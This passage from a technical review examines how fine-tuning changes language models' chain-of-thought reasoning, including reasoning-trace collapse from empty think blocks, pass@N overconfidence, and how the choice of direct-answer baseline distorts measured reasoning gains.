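| 14 × 12 = | 168 |
| 168 − 29 = | 139 |
| 139 × 3 = | 417 |

Once the model has written 168, it can read that number back instead of computing it again. Longer problems need more lines, but no line is harder than the others. But errors carry over. If the model writes 158 in the first line, correct arithmetic from there leads to $387.

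This account fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that reasoning mainly helps prompted models execute steps. A study of logic puzzles suggests that fine-tuning leaves the model dependent on its written steps. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to 12,700 puzzles. On a test set with proofs of up to 19 steps, the untrained model scored 31.7% with a direct prompt. Prompting it to reason step by step did not improve on this (29.3%), perhaps because such puzzles already lead a model to write out steps unprompted. Training on solutions in ordinary English raised accuracy to 67.5%.

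Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations, partly to see how early in a solution a model had reached the right verdict. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly improved the models' step-by-step writing and did little to help them reach the verdict internally. All four kinds of training data they built contained worked steps, so the study doesn't show how well the same model would have performed if trained on labels alone.

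### Direct answers after training on reasoning

Some of what a model learns from reasoning traces carries over to short answers. When Boizard and colleagues shuffled traces and ordinary answers together, student models whose data contained 25% to 50% traces kept their outputs short but still did much better at mathematics than students trained on ordinary answers alone. Above 50%, the students switched to writing long traces, which use more compute at test time.

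The industrial study *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* also found that fine-tuned models often did best with a direct prompt, in this case on multiple-choice questions about machinery, such as which sensor would give early warning of a particular fault. The researchers trained each of three student models, all with about 8 billion parameters, on each of three sets of roughly 6,200 reasoning traces written in different styles. They tested the nine resulting models with a direct prompt and three reasoning prompts. The direct prompt was best for six of the nine, compared with about two expected if all four prompts were equally good.

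The researchers take this to mean that a direct prompt is enough once a student has learned to reason from traces. However, a model trained on thousands of traces may well write out its reasoning even when asked for a direct answer. The result is therefore good evidence that these students didn't need a prompt that asks for reasoning, but weaker evidence that they didn't need to reason.

Another experiment left the traces out of training. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose only the right option. The traces are in the plainest of the three styles.

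| Student | Before training | Trained on traces | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 51.1 | 45.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4 | 44.0 | 51.8 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 38.1 | 33.0 |

Training on reasoning traces raised the scores of two student models by about 5 points and lowered the third's by nearly 8. The style of the traces made about as much difference. Llama's score ranged from 43.9% to 51.1% across the three styles, and one style gave a lower score than training on answers alone.

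Part of the improvement over the untrained models comes from learning to choose only one option, which has nothing to do with machinery. Before training, Ministral picked several options on 55% of the questions, which counted as a failure even if the right one was among them. After training on traces, it did so on 20%. Either kind of training data can teach this.

### Justifying the answer afterwards

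Putting the reasoning after the answer separates training from inference more strictly. A model writes from left to right, so a later justification can't change the answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, first tried this with a prompt that tells the model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. A user who doesn't want the justification can stop the model after the answer.

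The instruction alone raised scores in 99 of 117 comparisons across 13 models and 9 benchmarks. Sin and colleagues mostly report relative gains, such as 25% on the AMC, a set of American school competitions. These gains look large because the direct scores were low. Averaged over the ten open-weight models, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 16.5% on the AMC problems and from 4.7% to 5.7% on harder problems from the Harvard-MIT tournament. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it rose from 27.2% to 27.3%.

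The gains may arise because a model that will have to defend its answer draws on different patterns in its training data. Sin and colleagues propose a version of this explanation, in which the instruction to reason has an effect separate from that of the reasoning it produces.

They then trained the ten open-weight models on justifications. For a question x, its answer y and a justification of tokens c₁ to cₙ, the loss is

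loss = −Σ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁).

The sum leaves out the answer, so the training never directly raises the probability of answering y. It only teaches the model to explain y once y is given. Even so, direct answers improved in 91% of comparisons with the untrained models, and the trained models beat the prompt in 73%. The relative gains over ordinary direct answers were 44% on the AMC problems, 13% on graduate-level science questions and 2.8% on GSM8K.

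Since nothing precedes the answer, all of this improvement must come from the changed weights and the wording of the prompt. The improvement is small compared with the benefit Sprague and colleagues found on school mathematics when prompted models reasoned before answering. A justification written after the answer can't supply intermediate results for it, so it provides very little of that benefit, as the account of the pen problem would predict.

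### Drawing many answers

A developer can also spend test-time compute on many attempts at the same problem. This works well if a program can check the attempts, for instance by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. The usual measure is pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so for one problem

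pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a single problem, anything that raises p also raises pass@N. This is no longer true of an average over several problems. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, give an example with two problems. A confident model always solves the first and never solves the second. A hesitant model has a 10% chance on each. Their average scores are:

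| Attempts per problem | Confident model | Hesitant model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 16 | 50% | 81% |
| 50 | 50% | 99% |

The confident model gives the same wrong answer to the second problem every time, so more attempts don't help. The hesitant model overtakes it at seven attempts.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's confidence from low to high. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition problems with answers but no worked solutions (label-only fine-tuning) and tested it on 500 others. The table shows the results after each pass through the training data.

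| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The score with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by a third, but a developer who looked only at the first column would keep training. Over the same period, the model assigned increasingly high probabilities to its most likely answers, and few of the answers it was most confident about were right. Easy problems contributed most to the damage, and by late in the first pass, further training on the easiest ones already lowered pass@256. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

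The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a model can get the final answer right by guessing. Chen and colleagues also tested the 8B model on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 4,000 attempts, it scored 80.5% after one training pass and 35.8% after four. Random guessing would score 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. At large N, these scores mostly measure how widely a model spreads its guesses.

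Training on worked solutions harmed performance much less. After five passes, the same Llama model had a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@16 of 40.9%. Its pass@1 was only 2.5 points higher than in the last row of the table, but its pass@16 was 18 points higher. Its pass@16 was also more than 9 points above the label-only model's best. A model that writes out its working can reach different answers by different routes, so it doesn't settle on one answer as quickly.

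### Limiting confidence

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to train for pass@N directly. If p is now the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the loss for one example becomes

loss = −log (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 1 this is the ordinary loss, −log p. For larger N, each update equals the ordinary update multiplied by

F = N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

For N = 256, F is 0.88 when p is 0.1%, 0.21 when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is 5%. The model therefore stops learning from an example soon after p passes 1/N. Easy examples reach that point first, so they can no longer make the model overconfident.

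In the experiment with worked solutions, a version of this loss with N = 64 raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% after five passes, but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. No single N was best for every number of attempts, so a developer has to know how many attempts the model will get before choosing how to train it.

Formal proofs are a fairer test than answers alone, because a model is very unlikely to guess a long proof. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and limited the model's confidence in each step. They tested it on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal notation. With 4,000 attempts per problem, the ordinary model proved 37.4% of the problems, and the best of the models with limited confidence proved 39.5%.

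Combining models helped more. Five models trained with different limits on confidence together proved 43.6% of the problems with 20,000 attempts per problem, while the ordinary model proved 39.5% with the same number. Looser limits favour long proofs with few alternatives at each step, and tighter limits favour short proofs with many, so the models tend to succeed on different problems.

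## Fine-tuning that switches the reasoning off

Fine-tuning can teach a model to leave its think block empty or to stop halfway through a reasoning trace. If that model scores badly with thinking on, the score is little evidence of whether reasoning helps, because the evaluator is comparing direct answers with outputs whose reasoning is missing or cut short. This risk is greatest when a model trained only on answers has to reason at test time, a combination many studies don't test.

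### Early evidence from 2024

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, commonsense questions or school mathematics. Only the mathematics data contained worked steps. When prompted to reason step by step, all three models were less accurate on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K than before fine-tuning. Llama generally lost more accuracy than the GPT models.

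They also tested whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it influenced the answer. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked for the answer. In another, they replaced the later steps with dots. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps probably had no influence on it. After fine-tuning on medical or commonsense questions, Llama's answers stayed the same more often, so its reasoning had become less faithful. Fine-tuning changed the GPT models' results very little.

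An unchanged answer may only mean that the model has learned the task well and knows the answer before it writes the first step, which makes its reasoning redundant. But some of the traces had clearly got worse. In one published example, about a patient with a painful eye and blurred vision, the fine-tuned Llama lists these symptoms in step after step, each time adding that this "is a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately".

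These tests need a trace to examine. Models with a think block can fail in a simpler way, by not writing one.

### Reasoning-trace collapse

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, sort each response by the state of its trace:

- A valid trace is complete, has some content and can be separated from the answer.
- An empty trace has an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them.
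- A missing trace has no markers, so the response consists only of the answer.
- A truncated trace starts but never closes, because the model reaches the output limit or simply stops.

Twist and colleagues report the share of each kind, the overall accuracy and the accuracy among responses with a valid trace. This last figure falls if a model reasons badly after fine-tuning. If the model reasons as well as before but less often, the share of valid traces falls while the accuracy among those responses stays about the same. They treat this second pattern as the sign of reasoning-trace collapse. Their measures cover only the form of a trace, so the repetitive trace about the painful eye would count as valid if the model closed it properly.

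Researchers fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response gave an explanation and then the final answer, with no reasoning trace. They trained each model twice with LoRA and tested it on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a programming benchmark. The table shows the chemistry results, in per cent, for training data in each model's default format.

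| Model | Valid traces before | Valid traces after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 | 0.2 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 53.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 | 59.2 | 23.8 | 19.9 |

Three of the models almost entirely stopped reasoning about chemistry, while their accuracy rose by about 20 points or more. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have called the training a success, which it was for chemistry alone.

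Accuracy rose partly because fewer responses were cut off. Before fine-tuning, 27% of Qwen3's chemistry responses ended in a truncated reasoning trace and were counted as wrong. When Qwen3 completed its trace, it was right 39.6% of the time, so the improvement over those responses is closer to 15 points than 25.

### What an empty think block teaches

Training data without reasoning traces still has to fit the model's response format. Usually it has either an empty think block before the answer, which is the default for Qwen3-8B, or no think block at all, which is the default for the other three models.

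Fine-tuning on examples with an empty reasoning block teaches a model to skip its reasoning, because the ordinary fine-tuning loss has a term for every token of the desired output, including the marker that closes the block. Suppose that a reasoning model initially gives the closing marker a 1% probability of coming right after the opening marker. The loss for that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and raising the probability to 99% cuts it to about 0.01. The closing marker comes at the same place in every training example, whatever the question, so predicting it is one of the easiest things for the model to learn. At test time, the model opens the block, closes it immediately and answers.

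Qwen3 learned this quickly. Its share of valid traces on chemistry fell to about 10% after 400 of the 2,000 training steps and to zero by step 700. Leaving the block out has a similar effect because the model learns to start with the answer instead of opening a block.

The safer format depended on the model. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, 96.3% of Qwen3's traces were valid if its chemistry examples had no block, but only 60.2% were if they had an empty one. For Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning traces, all the traces were valid with the empty block and 58.6% were valid without it. Over 99% of Nemotron-7B's traces were valid with either format.

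The damage also depends on the subject of the training data. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with an empty block, valid traces disappeared on GSM8K and became rare on chemistry, but many remained on programming. Training on code did the most harm to programming. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also stopped reasoning about chemistry in both formats.

### Where the lost accuracy went

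With its default format, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.3% to 79.5% after the chemistry training. It was right in 98.4% of the responses that still had a valid trace. The accuracy a of the remaining responses follows from

79.5 = 0.602 × 98.4 + 0.398 × a,

which gives about 51%. (The rounded figures of 80%, 60% and 98% give 53%.) It is tempting to conclude that skipping the reasoning cost the model nearly half of these problems.

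The split doesn't prove this, because the problems on which the fine-tuned model still wrote a complete trace may have been easier. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if the original model had solved every problem in that group, it would have needed to solve at least 88% of the others to reach its overall score of 95.3%.

Truncated traces seem to explain the lost accuracy better. Their share rose from 1.6% of responses before fine-tuning to 18.2% after. A truncated trace has no answer after it, and the published scores fit the assumption that every one counted as wrong. The increase is therefore large enough to account for nearly all of the loss. Another 21.7% of responses had an empty trace. On the same assumption, these were right about 93% of the time, so skipping the think block did little harm on these problems.

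The chemistry examples had taught the model to explain before giving its final answer, so it probably still worked through the school mathematics problems after the empty block. The result therefore doesn't show that written working is unnecessary for these problems. As in the experiments on thinking leakage, an empty block doesn't guarantee a direct answer.

Twist and colleagues also checked whether the remaining traces had got worse. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 valid GSM8K traces correct before the chemistry training and 92 of 100 after it. Their conclusion that the model still reasons well when it reasons seems right for Qwen3. It doesn't hold for Llama-R1-8B, which reasoned worse after fine-tuning but no less often. With the empty block, every one of its GSM8K responses had a valid trace, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%.

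### Masking the empty block

The simplest remedy is to leave the empty block in the training text and take it out of the loss. With a mask mₜ that is 0 for the tokens of the block and 1 for all others, the loss becomes

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The model still reads the empty block and learns which answer should follow it, but the loss does not train it to produce an empty block. A stricter version also masks the question, so that the loss is computed only on the answer.

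Twist and colleagues compared both kinds of mask with distillation, in which GPT-5-mini wrote a short reasoning trace for each chemistry question. Masking needs no new data, while distillation requires a call to a larger model for every example. The table shows how each method affected GSM8K scores, with all figures in per cent.

| Chemistry training data | Qwen3-8B valid | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Llama-R1-8B valid | Llama-R1-8B accuracy | Olmo-3-7B valid | Olmo-3-7B accuracy |
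|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 98.4 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 99.6 | 96.5 |
| No think block | 96.3 | 96.3 | 58.6 | 69.9 | 44.9 | 41.4 |
| Empty block | 60.2 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| Empty block, masked | 99.8 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| Empty block and question masked | 99.6 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| Traces from GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 21.9 | 21.1 |

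For Qwen3 all three remedies worked, though so did simply leaving the block out. For Llama they restored the traces but not the accuracy.

Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, did worse with either mask than with an ordinary empty block, and training on traces harmed it most. Most of its failures were truncated traces, but few of those on GSM8K were caused by the output limit. In one run without a think block, 55.1% of the GSM8K traces were truncated, but only 0.4% of responses reached the limit. The model had ended its response inside the think block, so a larger token budget would not help. The GPT-5-mini traces all had closing markers, so a lack of such examples can't explain the failure. Twist and colleagues suspect an interaction with the reinforcement learning in Olmo's original training, but they did not test this.

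Keeping the reasoning brought no visible benefit on chemistry. With a mask, Qwen3 had a valid trace in 81% to 83% of its responses and scored 42.8% or 45.1%, depending on the mask. It scored 50.8% with GPT-5-mini's traces, and the version that had stopped reasoning scored 54.1%. Unfinished traces explain most of the masked models' deficit, since those models were right in 52% to 54% of the responses that had a valid trace. With 256 test questions, each score is uncertain by about 7 points, so the trace probably made little difference on chemistry. Masking is useful mainly for a developer who wants the model to keep reasoning about other subjects.

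### A tutoring classifier that solved the problem instead

In *GRADE*, the study of automatic evaluation for AI tutors, the model reads a conversation between a student and a tutor about a mathematics problem. It then judges the tutor's latest reply on one of four qualities, with "Yes", "No" or "To some extent". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 2,000 labelled replies for each quality. These are its macro-F1 scores with thinking off and on:

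| Quality of the reply | Prompt only, off | Prompt only, on | Fine-tuned, off | Fine-tuned, on | Fine-tuned with added examples, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Locates the mistake | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Gives guidance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Gives a next step | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Turning thinking on after fine-tuning severely lowered performance on all four qualities. The outputs contained an empty reasoning chain, followed by a solution to the student's mathematics problem instead of a label. Because the model was no longer doing the task it had learned, the drop is not evidence that reasoning leads to worse judgements about tutors.

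The prompt may have contributed. With thinking on, the prompt included an instruction to first analyse the student's response and identify the student's mistake, which is close to asking the model to solve the problem. The paper gives a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens in one place and a general limit of 64 new tokens in another, so it is unclear which limit applied. A 64-token limit could have cut a solution off before the model reached a label.

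The scores recovered once the researchers added 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data for each quality. Qwen3-14B had written these with thinking on, to supply more replies with the two rarer labels. *GRADE* presents the recovery as a sign that reasoning is better used for producing training data than for classifying. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the thinking mode started to work again. The paper describes the additions as tutor replies with labels and doesn't mention reasoning traces in the desired outputs. The recovery would be expected if the outputs did contain traces, because adding them would remove a format mismatch, but otherwise it remains unexplained.

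With the added examples, the model scored about the same with thinking as it had without it, so reasoning itself seems to add almost nothing on this task. Label-only training also does not always break the reasoning format. In the Netflix study, the label-only models still gave usable predictions when asked to reason, although their scores fell.

### Tumour codes without any thinking

Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) encountered a milder version of the problem in their study, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*. German hospitals have to report each tumour with a code from ICD-10, an international catalogue of diseases, such as C34.2 for a carcinoma in the middle lobe of the lung. They turned public catalogues into 518,116 short questions and answers, fine-tuned eight models on these and tested the models on 2,024 diagnoses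 from a hospital in Mainz.

Three of the models were Qwen3 models with a thinking mode. Their share of exactly correct codes, counting only answers in a readable format, rose as follows:

| Model | Before fine-tuning, direct | After fine-tuning, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.6% | 42.9% |

Before fine-tuning, reasoning did not raise accuracy on the exact code and often lowered it, although it helped slightly with the first three characters. This makes sense because the task depends mostly on knowing the catalogue. A model that doesn't know that C34.2 is the middle lobe of the lung can't work it out, but reasoning may still lead it to the right organ. Reasoning also took 8 to 37 seconds per question, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for a direct answer.

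When Lenz and colleagues then turned thinking on in the fine-tuned models, the models generally still answered without it. They suggest that, as in the chemistry experiments, this happened because the end-of-thinking marker came directly after the start-of-thinking marker in the training text. They computed the loss on the whole text of each example, including those markers. Masking the markers might have preserved the thinking mode, but nobody has tried this on the tumour data.

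The study therefore leaves the combination of label-only training and test-time reasoning untested, even though the researchers ran it. Someone who saw only the scores might have reported that reasoning had almost no effect. An evaluator has to read the outputs or count the valid traces to find out whether a model reasoned.

### The decision to reason and the ability to reason

A model that no longer reasons may have lost the ability, or it may still be able to reason but not start on its own. To distinguish these cases, Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested each model both answering freely and with an opened think block inserted at the start of its response, so that it started out reasoning. Inserting an opened think block is the reverse of the NoThinking method.

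Sheikh first trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The base model opened a think block in 39% of its free answers, and the trained models did so in all of theirs. Sheikh then trained the models further on material unrelated to mathematics. Two of these later stages used everyday instructions, and the harsher one had 20 updates at three times the earlier learning rate.

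After this stage, none of the 9B models opened a think block on their own, and their accuracy on 221 competition problems was only 22% to 34%. When the block was opened for them, most were as accurate as before. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the block opened.

| Model | Before the instructions | After the instructions | After 5 updates of reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7 | 95.6 | not tested |
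| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| 579 problems, a new solution each time | 94.6 | 94.9 | not tested |
| 579 solutions, about 8 times each | 95.4 | 59.3 | 93.9 |

The later training stopped the first three models from reasoning on their own, but they were still able to reason. An evaluator who tested them only with free answers would have seen a loss of more than 60 points and could easily have concluded that they had lost the ability to do mathematics.

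The model that had seen the same solutions about eight times each lost much more. Opening the reasoning block was not enough, because the model often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped too early recovered 41% of its extra loss compared with the model that saw each solution once. Five updates of training on new worked solutions closed almost the whole gap. Those solutions might have retaught the model some mathematics, so Sheikh also trained it on reasoning about everyday requests, with almost no mathematics in it. Twenty updates of this brought the model back to 94.0%, quickly restoring the habit of reasoning to the end that it had lost.

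This extra loss occurred in every run, though its size varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated solutions. With the block opened, the same model's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.0% after a gentler stage of one pass through 8,544 instructions at the original learning rate. Merging the trained adapter into the base weights and starting a new adapter prevented that loss.

The ability does not always survive fine-tuning. Sheikh put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, through the same pass of everyday instructions. Its accuracy fell from about 70% to 27% when it answered freely and to 25% when the reasoning block was opened for it, so opening the block did not recover any of the loss. The 20 harsher updates also erased a newly learned skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, regardless of how the models had learned it. The decision to reason seems to be more fragile than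 the ability when the model had the ability before the reasoning training began, as Qwen3.5 did with competition mathematics.

Olmo-3-7B partly matches this pattern. Its prompt template always opens the think block, so the model can't omit it. Instead, it failed by stopping before the block was closed, as Sheikh's repeatedly trained model often did. Sheikh accepted final answers written inside an unclosed block, but Olmo's unfinished responses all seem to have been marked wrong. Some of Olmo's lost accuracy may therefore come from correct answers that the scoring program missed.

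Opening the reasoning block would also be a useful test for the chemistry and tumour models, and neither study reports trying it. Those models may have learned to close a block as soon as it opens, so the evaluator would also have to write the first few words of the reasoning. If the models then reasoned normally, the evaluator could compare direct answers with reasoning using the fine-tuned weights.

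## How the baseline, the metric and the sample change the result

Some fine-tuned models skip the reasoning that an evaluator asked for. A model may also write out its working when asked for only the answer, and the score for "direct answers" then includes part of the benefit of reasoning. In their November 2026 study, Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons of prompting methods, many of which involved chain-of-thought, found that in 16 nothing prevented this, and then measured how much it matters.

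### Requested and forced answers

They tested 36 models: 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, six larger open-weight ones, and Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. The questions came from GSM8K, from the competition problems of MATH-500, from the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and from HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered in three conditions:

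- With chain-of-thought, the prompt adds "Let's think step by step."
- In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the prompt is the same, but the evaluator also writes the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens (64 on HotpotQA).

Small changes in a prompt's wording and layout can shift a model's accuracy, so Ariel and colleagues drew 24 prompt templates at random, used each one in all three conditions and averaged the gains.

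A requested answer counts as long if it runs past 16 tokens, and w is a model's share of long answers. On average, w was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, and on GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% between models. A judge model checked 2,525 of the requested answers for steps towards the answer, such as a calculation. It found them in at most 1% of the short answers, and in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, for example by restating the question, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

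A firmer instruction helped only partly. Every answer on GSM8K was long when the prompt had no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when it forbade showing working "under any circumstances".

### Why Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points or 16.0

On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, chain-of-thought raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over its forced answers (12.5 to 19.5). Only the baseline differed, since both comparisons used the same model, problems and chain-of-thought answers.

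The length of the requested answers explains most of the gap. Let C be the accuracy with chain-of-thought, F the accuracy of forced answers and R the accuracy of requested ones. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

and therefore

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the requests, so the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The gain over requested answers is small because the model already wrote out its reasoning in most of them, so it doesn't show that written reasoning is of little use to this model.

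The formula's assumption is only roughly true. Across the 29 smaller models on MATH-500, 38.0% of long requested answers were right. On the same questions, 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers were right, so the unprompted reasoning closed about 70% of the gap between forced answers and chain-of-thought. The correction didn't help at all on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names and length therefore doesn't indicate reasoning.

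### Comparisons that change direction

Because w differs so much between models, the choice of baseline also affects which model seems to benefit more. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of the 29 models to see which gained more from chain-of-thought. Switching the baseline reversed the order for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching only the template reversed it for 4% to 8% of pairs.

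Some of these reversals matter little because the two models had almost the same gain. But on MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of these changed order. On BIG-Bench Hard, only 12 of 296 pairs had such a large reversal, with the larger models included and correct answers accepted in any format.

The choice of baseline can also change whether a general claim holds. Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. In the new data, this held on MATH-500 for seven of eight model series when the baseline used requested answers, but for only four when it used forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held for six series with requested answers and all eight with forced answers.

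Few-shot prompting produced the clearest reversal. Five solved examples, each showing only a question and its answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.67 points with requested answers and raised it by 2.87 points with forced ones. The examples had taught the models to reply with a bare answer, and w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. By a rough calculation, that drop is enough to explain the difference. Without examples, requested answers scored about 8 points higher than forced ones, mostly because of the unprompted working. The examples removed that advantage and added about 3 points of their own, for a net change of about −5.

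In their classification experiments, Guo and colleagues asked for direct answers but didn't enforce them. Where four examples appeared to help or hurt Qwen3-8B's direct answers, part of the change could come from the model writing less before its label.

### What this implies for fine-tuned models

Ariel and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so what follows is an inference from their results. Label-only fine-tuning shows a model thousands of bare answers, while few-shot prompting shows it five, so fine-tuning should suppress unprompted reasoning at least as strongly. If so, a requested baseline measures a mixture of direct and reasoned answers for the prompted model before training, but only direct answers for the fine-tuned one.

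In the invented example below, half of the prompted model's requested answers are long, and none of the fine-tuned model's are. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Forced | Requested | With reasoning | Gain over forced | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 60 | 68 | 76 | 16 | 8 |
| Label-only fine-tuning | 72 | 72 | 75 | 3 | 3 |

With forced answers, training raised direct accuracy by 12 points and cut the reasoning gain from 16 points to 3. With requested answers, training seems to have raised direct accuracy by only 4 points and cut the gain from 8 to 3. The baseline with requested answers thus understates both how much the model learned and how much of the reasoning gain the training replaced.

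Training on worked solutions or with rewards can cause the opposite error, because it may increase the reasoning in a model's "direct" answers. Liu and Honavar traced much of the improvement from training with thinking off to a shift towards the thinking mode. When they added the same shift to the original models' activations, without any training, accuracy rose by 92% to 110% of the best checkpoint's gain. The gain from reasoning may therefore shrink after such training simply because both columns of the grid now include reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) accordingly recommends testing whether training adds a new capability separately from whether it changes how the model accesses one it already had.

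Yes/no classification is probably less affected, since Lei and colleagues found explicit inference in only 5% of yes/no answers with thinking off, compared with 46% of multiple-choice answers. When they gave Qwen3-32B the same mathematics problems in different formats, they found inference in 37% of its answers when it had to confirm or reject a proposed result, and in 90% when it had to produce the result itself.

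### Hybrid models with thinking off

Evidence from 2025 suggests that turning off a model's thinking mode doesn't fully stop it from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compares Qwen3-8B with thinking off and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. On AIME problems, Qwen3 wrote 4,062 tokens per answer and the older model wrote 1,729. Across three test sets, Qwen3's answers contained hundreds of words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the older model's contained none. A judge model found reasoning outside the empty think block in 92% to 100% of the answers from three sizes of Qwen3.

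The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three sets of 80,000 examples and tested the results on MATH-500:

| Training answers | Accuracy, thinking off | Tokens, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 53.1% | 430 | not tested |
| With thinking | not tested | not tested | 86.7% |
| Mixture of both | 77.4% | 2,971 | 86.1% |

The hybrid model gains 8.7 points from turning thinking on. Its advantage over the model trained only on answers without thinking is 33 points. The two models have different weights, so this larger gap doesn't measure the gain from reasoning, but it suggests how much of the benefit the hybrid model already gets with thinking off. Even the 53.1% isn't a pure baseline, since a 430-token answer has room for several reasoning steps.

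*Path-Lock Expert* describes the result as an "unstable halfway mode" between direct answering and reasoning. Forcing the think block to stay empty doesn't reliably prevent it either. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recover their reasoning steps after a prefix that suppresses explicit thinking. But training can reduce how much a model reasons with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that training with more examples without thinking, and with a first phase devoted to reasoning alone, cut the average answer with thinking off from 1,085 to 585 tokens on MATH-500 and kept accuracy about the same.

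### The case against forcing

Forcing an answer also has a weakness, because models rarely begin a reply in the middle of an answer box. Lei and colleagues tested the effect by starting four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open box. Compared with turning thinking off, this lowered accuracy by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open questions.

Much of the drop on open questions is to be expected, because the models can no longer work through the problem before answering. This explains the drop on yes/no questions less well. On those questions, a strict instruction to answer without reasoning removed almost all visible reasoning, yet accuracy stayed at about 84%. With the prefilled opening, it was 75%. Some models left the box empty or never closed it. Others gave an answer, reasoned about it and then gave a different one, but the scoring counted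 only the first.

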